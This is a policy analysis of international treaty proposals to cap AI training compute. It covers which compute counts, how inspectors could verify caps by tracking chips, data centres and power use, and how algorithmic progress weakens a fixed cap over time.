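A drafter also has to decide which computing counts as training. Excluding any type of computing gives developers a reason to shift work into it. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

| Practice | What a developer could do if it did not count | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Move work from pretraining to later stages | Counts |
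| Reinforcement learning | Have the model make millions of attempts and report only the updates to its parameters | Counts under the general rule, but not the training of a separate model that grades the attempts |
| Synthetic data (text written by a model) | Spend compute on producing better training data | Counts, including data the developer throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible |
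| Distillation | Transfer abilities from a model above the cap | The stronger model's training does not count |
| Merging | Train several models below the cap and combine them | The training of all the combined parameters counts |
| Splitting a run | Train in stages, or pass a half-trained model to another company | Counts cumulatively, including the training behind any parameters the developer starts from |
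| Continued training | Keep improving a model that predates the rule | Counts towards the model's total, but a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only after substantial further training |

The Commission also excludes evaluations and research experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. These exceptions are fair to developers but hard to check with the hardware method, because an hour of excluded research can look the same as an hour of training. Erben and colleagues point out that the usual measurements cannot separate two jobs running on one chip, so they advise against excluding particular techniques. A safer rule for a treaty would count everything run on a training cluster unless the developer shows that it qualifies for an exception.

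**Post-training and reinforcement learning.** In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was about pretraining, and that fine-tuning used too little compute to matter and happened too often to keep re-measuring. The argument about size is now weaker. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for R1, its reasoning model, on post-training, which they say they would not have expected a year earlier. They would still let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that is up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what the MIRI draft allows for all post-training of an existing model.

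The parameter formula also fails for reinforcement learning, because much of the compute goes to generating attempts rather than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's practice games count under the second condition.

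**Synthetic data and distillation.** By the same test, Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic text, because its producer could reuse the text to train any model. The Commission counts this compute if the data is private. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A state could exploit this exemption by publishing a huge synthetic dataset for its own laboratories to use.

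In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, generates a trillion tokens of text, using two operations per active parameter per token. A student with 20 billion parameters then trains on that text.

- Training the student: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP
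- Writing the text: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the teacher: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Under the Commission's rules, the student's total is 1.2 × 10^23 if the text is public and 9.2 × 10^23 if it is private. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be about 3.7 × 10^25, roughly 300 times the lowest figure. The MIRI draft would permit the student, subject to inspection, under either of the Commission's counts, but would ban it if the teacher's training were included.

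None of these numbers is a good measure of what the student learned. Counting the teacher's training would ban every student of a large model, however weak, and the teacher may belong to a foreign company that has never disclosed its compute. Excluding the teacher's training lets developers transfer abilities from existing large models into new ones that comply with the cap. DeepSeek did something like this when it distilled reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1 models. It reports only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, or 0.2% of the model's total training chip-hours.

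It may be better to regulate distillation as a method than to look for the right compute figure. The MIRI draft already requires runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only approved techniques. Its technical body could refuse to approve distillation from any teacher above the cap, and the student in the example would need approval however its compute is counted.

**Merged models and split runs.** Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters or by making each one a component of a larger mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that are combined in the second way. They suggest counting only the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining models adds less ability than the sum implies, though they concede that developers could hide compute this way. The Commission's rule adds the figures, which gives 10^26. That probably overstates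 the combined model's ability, but a treaty should prefer this rule, because counting only the largest figure would let a party build a very large model from smaller ones that are each within the limit.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define the caps for "any training run", but neither their definitions nor their article on training adds successive runs together. Under a literal reading, a developer could train one model in 101 runs of 9.95 × 10^21 FLOP. The total would be just over the 10^24 cap, yet no single run would be large enough to need approval. Inspectors would probably notice this at a monitored data centre, but they would have to argue that the 101 runs were really one. The drafters could fix this by requiring a running total of training compute for each set of model parameters. Any model that starts from those parameters would inherit the total, whoever trains it and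 wherever the chips are.

If a treaty caps a model's running total of training compute, any further training of a model already over the cap when the treaty took effect would be illegal, including small safety fixes. The MIRI draft gives these models a separate allowance of 10^23 FLOP. EU law uses a relative test for a different purpose, which is to decide whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only if the company uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that fallback thresholds apply to companies that cannot know or estimate the original figure.

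A relative allowance would be a mistake in a treaty because it permits the most additional compute for the models that need the most caution. One-third of Llama 3.1 405B's original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than 100 times MIRI's fixed allowance and more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

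## Checking a compute limit by tracking chips and data centres

To check how much compute went into a model, a rival government needs to know how many chips the developer has and what those chips did. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three jobs. Inspectors must keep newly made chips from leaving the tracked supply, find undeclared chips, and confirm that declared chips do only permitted work.

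A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a verification scheme as about as strong as its weakest part. For example, excellent meters in every known data centre achieve little if 10,000 chips are running somewhere else.

Governments could start on some of this work within a year. The estimates below come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher was later the first author on the MIRI draft treaty.

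| Job | Measure | What inspectors learn | Feasibility | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Inspectors and cameras in chip factories | How many chips each factory makes | High | Under 1 year |
| New chips | Registry of owners and locations | Where each chip should be | High | Under 1 year |
| Hidden capacity | Satellite images | Which buildings might be data centres | High | Under 1 year |
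| Hidden capacity | Spies, interviews, whistleblowers | What insiders know | High | Under 1 year |
| Declared chips | Joint monitoring of a site's entrances | Whether chips have come or gone | High | Under 2 years |
| Declared chips | Sensors for power and network traffic | Roughly what kind of work chips are doing | High | 1–3 years |
| Declared chips | Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the owner described it truthfully | Medium | 1–5 years |
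| Declared chips | A data centre that both sides trust | The results of checks on secret material | Medium | 1–6 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that engineers still have to invent something, which fewer than 200 experts could probably do in a year. The estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

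### New chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these processors need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to watch.

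Inspectors could count at several of these points and compare the results. If the memory makers have shipped enough memory for a million processors but the packaging plants report only 900,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference.

Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and shipping to a declared data centre. A registry would record each chip's owner and location, and every sale would require an update. A printed serial number is too easy to copy, so each chip would need a secret digital key or some other identifier that nobody can reproduce.

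To check the registry, inspectors visit data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the company has moved only 16, the most the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, inspectors would have to look for about 17,000 chips to have the same chance of discovering that one is missing. Cameras and guarded exits reduce this work, because inspectors needn't recount chips they know have stayed in the building.

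Chips might eventually report their own locations by responding to signals from servers in known places. The delay in a chip's response would show roughly how far it was from the server. Scher and Thiergart think this is two to four years away, and the method works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key.

A registry of owners doesn't show who is using the chips. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. Cloud companies would therefore have to report as well. The UN Board describes one scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company confirms the notice before it provides the chips.

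The registry could count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Any such conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and other ways that affect training.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could do this first job today. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few plants that matter. A secret factory for frontier chips is not a realistic threat yet, because it would be too large and complex to hide. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This matters because China has its own supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are one of five groups that provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Under an agreement,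 Washington would have to trust the inspectors in Chinese factories, and Beijing would have to trust those at TSMC.

### Hidden capacity

Tracking new chips doesn't locate the millions that companies have already bought. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI's researchers traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but only about 3 million (15% of the total) to a facility they could locate. Of the 4.5 million with no named owner, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

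Governments could probably do better. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so the 15% is a minimum. But nobody has counted the chips, so its ownership figures are estimates from company disclosures and analysts' reports.

Satellites can reliably find the buildings that house hidden chips when a site draws more than about 10 MW, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. A site that size produces so much heat that it needs cooling equipment rarely seen on such a small building. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

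The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of software that classifies satellite images. The software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are not much evidence, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. But none of the sites in the test had been deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is trying to conceal them, though they consider the larger ones difficult to conceal.

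Inspectors can use electricity records to identify sites that might be data centres. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and many smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar, steady demand. For sites above 0.1 MW, enough for 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

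People may be a better source of evidence than buildings. Developers credited 287 contributors for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. Anyone who works on such a model could report a violation, as could the people who build or maintain the data centre. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them quickly. It is unclear how well they would work against a state that uses a small, loyal team and watches it closely. Such a team could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

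### Three days or eight years

How much a hidden site matters depends on where the treaty sets its cap. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s do

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

At that speed, a site at the limit of what satellites reliably find could pass 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI cap and the strictest in the draft treaties, in about three days. It would need about eight years to reach 10^27, the cap in the loosest drafts.

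| Cap | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Share of the 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 3 days | 80 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 29 days | 800 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 8 years | 80,000 | 1 in 250 |

To rule out a year-long secret run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but about 80 of the world's frontier chips, which no inspectorate could do. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they could lose track of tens of thousands of chips and still be fairly confident that no one had secretly exceeded it.

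A cap on computing speed is easier to compare with what satellites can see. Miotti and colleagues set their cap at 10^19 FLOP/s, almost exactly the rated 16-bit speed of 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would have a good chance of spotting an unconcealed site large enough to exceed it. However, the same draft requires a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, and satellite images would not help inspectors find a site that small.

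A high cap is easier to verify mainly because it forbids less. A year-long training run on 10,000 H100s would use about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than went into most of the Claude models released in 2026. That run would be within a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it would exceed MIRI's cap more than a hundredfold, and inspectors might never find out about it.

A low cap may still be worth having. It would stop the large, open projects that employ most of the talent and use most of the chips, and a secret project with 10,000 chips would progress more slowly than those projects do now. But a rival's secret models might exceed the cap, so a party to such a treaty should estimate how large a training run the biggest site it could have missed would support, and decide whether it can accept that risk.

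The eight-year figure will also shrink as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for five years, a 10 MW site will hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s and reach 10^27 FLOP in ten months. The parties may also have to lower the cap as algorithms improve.

Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 MW. Even if dividing the work made the run 30% longer, the sites could together reach 10^27 FLOP in about a year, and each would be too small to find reliably by satellite. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. The 20 sites would need 100,000 chips in total, and inspectors with a good chip registry should notice that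 so many were missing.

### Declared chips

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still establish what the chips are being used for. The simplest methods are physical, such as working at the site, questioning staff and examining equipment. If the operator cannot account for a data centre's work, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from such inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. Switching chips off is the most reliable method but the most expensive, so researchers are looking for ways to let permitted work continue.

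Suppose a company declares that it used 10,000 H100s over the past month to answer customers' questions and train small models. Inspectors need to check that this work happened as described and that it used all the chips' available computing time.

**Re-running samples.** The company keeps a transcript of its training run, containing the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors choose segments at random, repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next on computers they trust, and check whether they get approximately the same model. If a tenth of the segments are false, 30 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. In a run with 3,000 segments, repeating those 30 takes 1% of the original compute.

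The transcript should begin with parameters that inspectors can confirm are random. Otherwise the company could present the last stage of a long run as a short new one. A more serious weakness is that a skilled cheat might be able to fabricate a convincing transcript of training that never took place. Researchers have designed tests to detect such forgeries, but they don't yet know how well the tests would work against a determined state.

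Inspectors check for undeclared work by comparing what a company declares with the total its chips could have done, using readings such as power consumption. Small errors matter a great deal under a low cap. If inspectors can account for 95% of a month's work on 10,000 H100s, the other 5% is enough for 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate the company could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in two months, but would need about 160 years to reach 10^27. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips will leave a margin of error. Making it small might take a sensor for every data-centre chip, which means producing and installing millions.

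A meter on a data centre's power supply may be enough to show that training is happening. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a much less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When operators did not try to hide their training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

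Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of evading the detector. Only one worked, and it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, this strategy also took 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. A cheat would therefore need more chip-hours, which makes the other two jobs easier.

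These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data. The detector also responds to other work with a similar rhythm, and the rhythm alone cannot show whether a training run is within the treaty's limit. Measurements closer to the chip contain more detail but are not always harder to fool. Kimpson and colleagues cite one experiment in which a fast probe on the chips' power cables identified the type of work with 97% accuracy. In another, readings from the chips' own counters identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work.

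Even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms when many sites are monitored. If each of 1,000 sites had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, inspectors would get about one a day. A treaty therefore needs an agreed response that doesn't begin with an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, if necessary, a temporary pause.

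**Watching or limiting the network.** Inspectors could also record random samples of the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared work. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer the cruder method of limiting the connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. This needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. However, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months, so the method suits a high cap much better than a low one like MIRI's.

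Experts disagree about how soon these methods will be usable. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but that new features inside the chips would take years. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology.

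The two reports differ mainly in what they expect states to tolerate. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. If states did let foreign inspectors walk through their data centres and read their code, checks could begin much sooner.

### Old stock, secrets and gaming cards

The most immediate objection is that the registry would start too late, because about a million chips may already be held by unknown owners. Together, these chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month. That is an extreme case, since they would draw about 1,000 MW and nobody could hide them all in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that the problem occurs only once, when the agreement begins, because a hidden stock cannot grow if inspectors control all new chips. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors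 could trace many existing chips. Both replies are fair, but they help a treaty with a high cap much more than one with a cap so low that 80 missing chips could exceed it.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a transcript that lets an inspector repeat a training run would also let a rival copy the model. *AI Verification* (Harack et al., 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. In its proposed scheme, equipment at the developer's site produces a short code for each piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the codes match and run the agreed checks, and only the results leave the building.

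Nobody has yet built such a data centre for two rival powers. Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the chips, and the record of hardware security is not reassuring. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security component that had a high official certification. The sensors in developers' own data centres raise a similar worry, because they could be spying devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published sensor design and take apart a random sample to check that the sensors match it.

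States may be willing to reveal where their chips are, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though that information could have helped an attacker. Military data centres are more difficult, because inspectors might see unrelated secrets. Both Harack and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart advise states to keep AI chips away from sensitive sites. States would have to do this before the treaty takes effect. Exempting military sites instead would allow the projects that rivals fear most.

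The last objection concerns chips that the treaty doesn't cover. Scher and Thiergart borrow their definition of an AI chip from American export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance for its size and whether its maker markets it for data centres. The US government has already had to revise those criteria once. Harack and colleagues say the most powerful gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and suggest either regulating these cards or limiting what they can do for AI.

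Scher and Thiergart reply that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone who assembled a large amount of consumer hardware. This is plausible for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, since reaching it in a year would take cards equivalent to 80,000 H100s. It is much less plausible for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would take the equivalent of only 80 H100s. A treaty with a cap that low would also have to cover gaming cards, which would give inspectors a reason to visit people's homes.

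## Keeping a compute limit meaningful as algorithms improve

The 80 chips that could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP matter because of the model they could train in a year. Each year, algorithmic progress (better training methods and data) lets the same chips train a more capable model. Researchers usually express this progress as a factor, g, by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

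If g stays constant, a cap of C permits after t years what a cap of

C × g^t

permitted at the start. With g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP acts like 2.7 × 10^25 after three years. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by three every year, and it would fall to 10^22, the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3).

Algorithmic progress also makes small clusters more capable. At g = 3, a single H100 could do as much after two and a half years as 16 H100s, the number the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, can do at the start. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and would not want anyone to try.

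### How fast a cap loosens

The figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset are, and the other letters, apart from N and D, are constants fitted to data. The paper then uses effective values of N and D that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. Fitting this to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 gave a g of about 3, or a 22,000-fold saving over the whole period.

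The method assumes that every laboratory had equally good algorithms in any given year, which is clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author, concedes that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a different method. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability scale. Within families of models that share a recipe, such as Meta's LLaMA, capability rose by 0.168 units whenever compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among the best models of each period, better methods added 0.297 units a year at constant compute. The compute that a year of better methods replaces is therefore

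g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 0.168, which is an average over three families of four models each. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a g of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was about 60× per year and the median was 16×. Results for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which one commenter took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The same commenter suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the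 average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Scher's overall guess is 20× per year.

Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because of distillation. Under a cap below the existing frontier, like MIRI's, capabilities would probably rise at the catch-up rate until models matched the best pre-treaty models and had no stronger ones to learn from.

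| Estimate | What it covers | g | Range | What a 10^24 cap acts like after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined test scores, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 | 10^27 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Scher's judgement of catch-up, including post-training | 20 | 2–200 | 8 × 10^27 |

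If Ho's latest figure is right, in three years the strictest cap in the draft treaties would permit models as capable as those the loosest cap permits today. Ho adds that the figure is a rough guess and might change from day to day.

Some other methods give lower figures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete, though it relies on only two model families to separate the effect of compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of running open models, which is related to training efficiency but not the same. A drafter who assumes threefold progress is therefore using the low end of the evidence. None of these estimates covers most of 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster than before.

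### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula also assumes that g is the same for runs of every size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same assumption and lists it as a weakness in the data. If g is larger for large runs, a low cap loosens more slowly than a high one.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the modern components of a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones. Together, the innovations they tested, including the transformer itself, saved less than tenfold in compute. From other research, they estimated that the remaining innovations saved less than another tenfold. The combined saving at small scale is therefore less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

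Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, makes it 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements in the calculation together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

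This is encouraging for a treaty because it suggests that much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap stops the runs from growing. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measurement depends on the baseline. The efficiency of the latest transformers seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but the same models show a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

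But their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for 10^22 and above are a very long extrapolation. They also ran no experiments on training data or post-training. Ho points out that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. A cap also can't prevent another idea as good as the transformer, which Scher and colleagues count as two years of ordinary progress in one step. A jump that large might give inspectors none of the warning they would get from steady progress.

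### What a training cap misses

By 2023, Davidson and colleagues had estimated that individual post-training techniques were usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, according to Epoch AI's list of published estimates. Ho and Arden Berg's 2025 estimate fits that range: early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the compute. Nobody has a good estimate of how much post-training improves each year, because developers publish so little about how much compute they use for it.

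These gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Progress did not speed up on one test that bars outside tools and allows only five attempts to submit working code, perhaps because developers had not trained for those conditions. A state that directed its reinforcement learning at weapons research might likewise make gains there that general tests would not reveal.

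A compute cap limits the number of operations, not what each one achieves, even if it counts reinforcement learning, as the cap in MIRI's draft agreement does. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, of which post-training was perhaps 20%, or 8 × 10^23. That is eight times what the draft allows for post-training an existing model, so the rule would have prohibited R1 as DeepSeek built it. If post-training became ten times as efficient each year, the same improvement would fit within the limit after 11 months. If it became three times as efficient each year, this would take just under two years.

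A training cap does not cover inference compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons at enormous length, it may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. However, under the MIRI draft, inspectors must permit inference on existing models, so they would need new instructions. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests counting inference compute toward thresholds. That could work for a threshold that triggers testing, but a ban based on it would be easy to evade because a user can divide one long task into many short ones.

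Prompting and tools also fall outside the limit, because they don't change the model's parameters. The draft's list of approved techniques doesn't cover them, though its separate restrictions on research do cover better inference methods.

### Whether a cap would slow research

A compute cap might by itself slow algorithmic progress. Researchers often need large experiments to learn which ideas work, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that some valuable ideas may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and increases it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could not see its full value. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

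This argument is much stronger for a low cap than for a high one. A cap of 10^27 FLOP restricts only future models, so it would hardly hinder research today. Even MIRI's cap allows training runs about 77 times as large as those of the 2023 models that Gundlach and colleagues used as a reference point.

A cap on each run also leaves the number of runs unlimited. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of progress as AI's research ability multiplied by the square root of the compute devoted to research. If that compute doubles every six months, it quadruples each year and the pace doubles. After three years, research would move eight times as fast even if AI's research ability had not improved. The square root is an assumption, but more total compute would still speed up research under the cap as long as small experiments are of some use.

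AI is already adding to the research effort. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which the share of working days on which its contributors completed very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Programming is a large part of AI research, though not all of it.

Experts disagree about how much automated research will improve algorithmic efficiency. An Epoch AI report from July 2026 argues that millions of automated researchers could still be held back by difficulty dividing up their work and combining the results. Ho expects a shortage of compute to constrain progress strongly, but still gives about a 15% chance to a roughly 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automation. In that case, training under a cap of 10^24 could achieve what had required 10^29 twelve months earlier, and none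 of the published caps would be an effective limit.

It would therefore be a mistake to rely on the cap to slow research enough. The cap may delay an architectural advance as important as the transformer, but it would do much less to stop improvements in data and reinforcement learning, which developers can often test on models they are allowed to train.

### Setting the cap low from the start

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If the cap is M times lower than the compute at which models become dangerous, and better algorithms reduce that compute by a factor of g each year, the margin lasts log M ÷ log g years.

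| Margin | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1 year | 9 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |

Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so nobody knows how large the margin is. MIRI acknowledges this in explaining its choice of 10^24. It could not use scaling laws to find the dangerous level, because they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. Some existing models may already be close to dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. MIRI therefore set the cap below the 2025 frontier, at a level where a training run would cost about a million dollars.

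MIRI also allowed for algorithmic progress during the one or two years it expected to pass before the treaty took effect. At g = 3, two years of progress would use up a ninefold margin. At Scher's estimate of g = 20, they would use up a 400-fold margin, so when the treaty took effect, the compute allowed under the cap could achieve as much as 4 × 10^26 FLOP could when MIRI proposed it. That is 100 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1, one of the models MIRI meant the cap to stay below.

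MIRI admits it is betting that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using methods from before the treaty, or with 10^22 FLOP using methods discovered illegally afterwards. One reader replied that 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which is about 27 hours on a single H100. No inspectorate could enforce a limit that low, and the reader advised having a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing it.

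A wider margin bans more harmless models from the first day. It requires no new kind of inspection, but inspectors have to account for more of the world's chips.

### Lowering the cap later

A treaty could instead schedule reductions in the cap, for example dividing it by three every year. Governments would not have to renegotiate, and developers could plan ahead. But negotiators would have to fix the rate in advance. If they assume that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year and the true figure is 10, the cap will be 37 times too loose after three years, and the opposite error would make it 37 times too strict.

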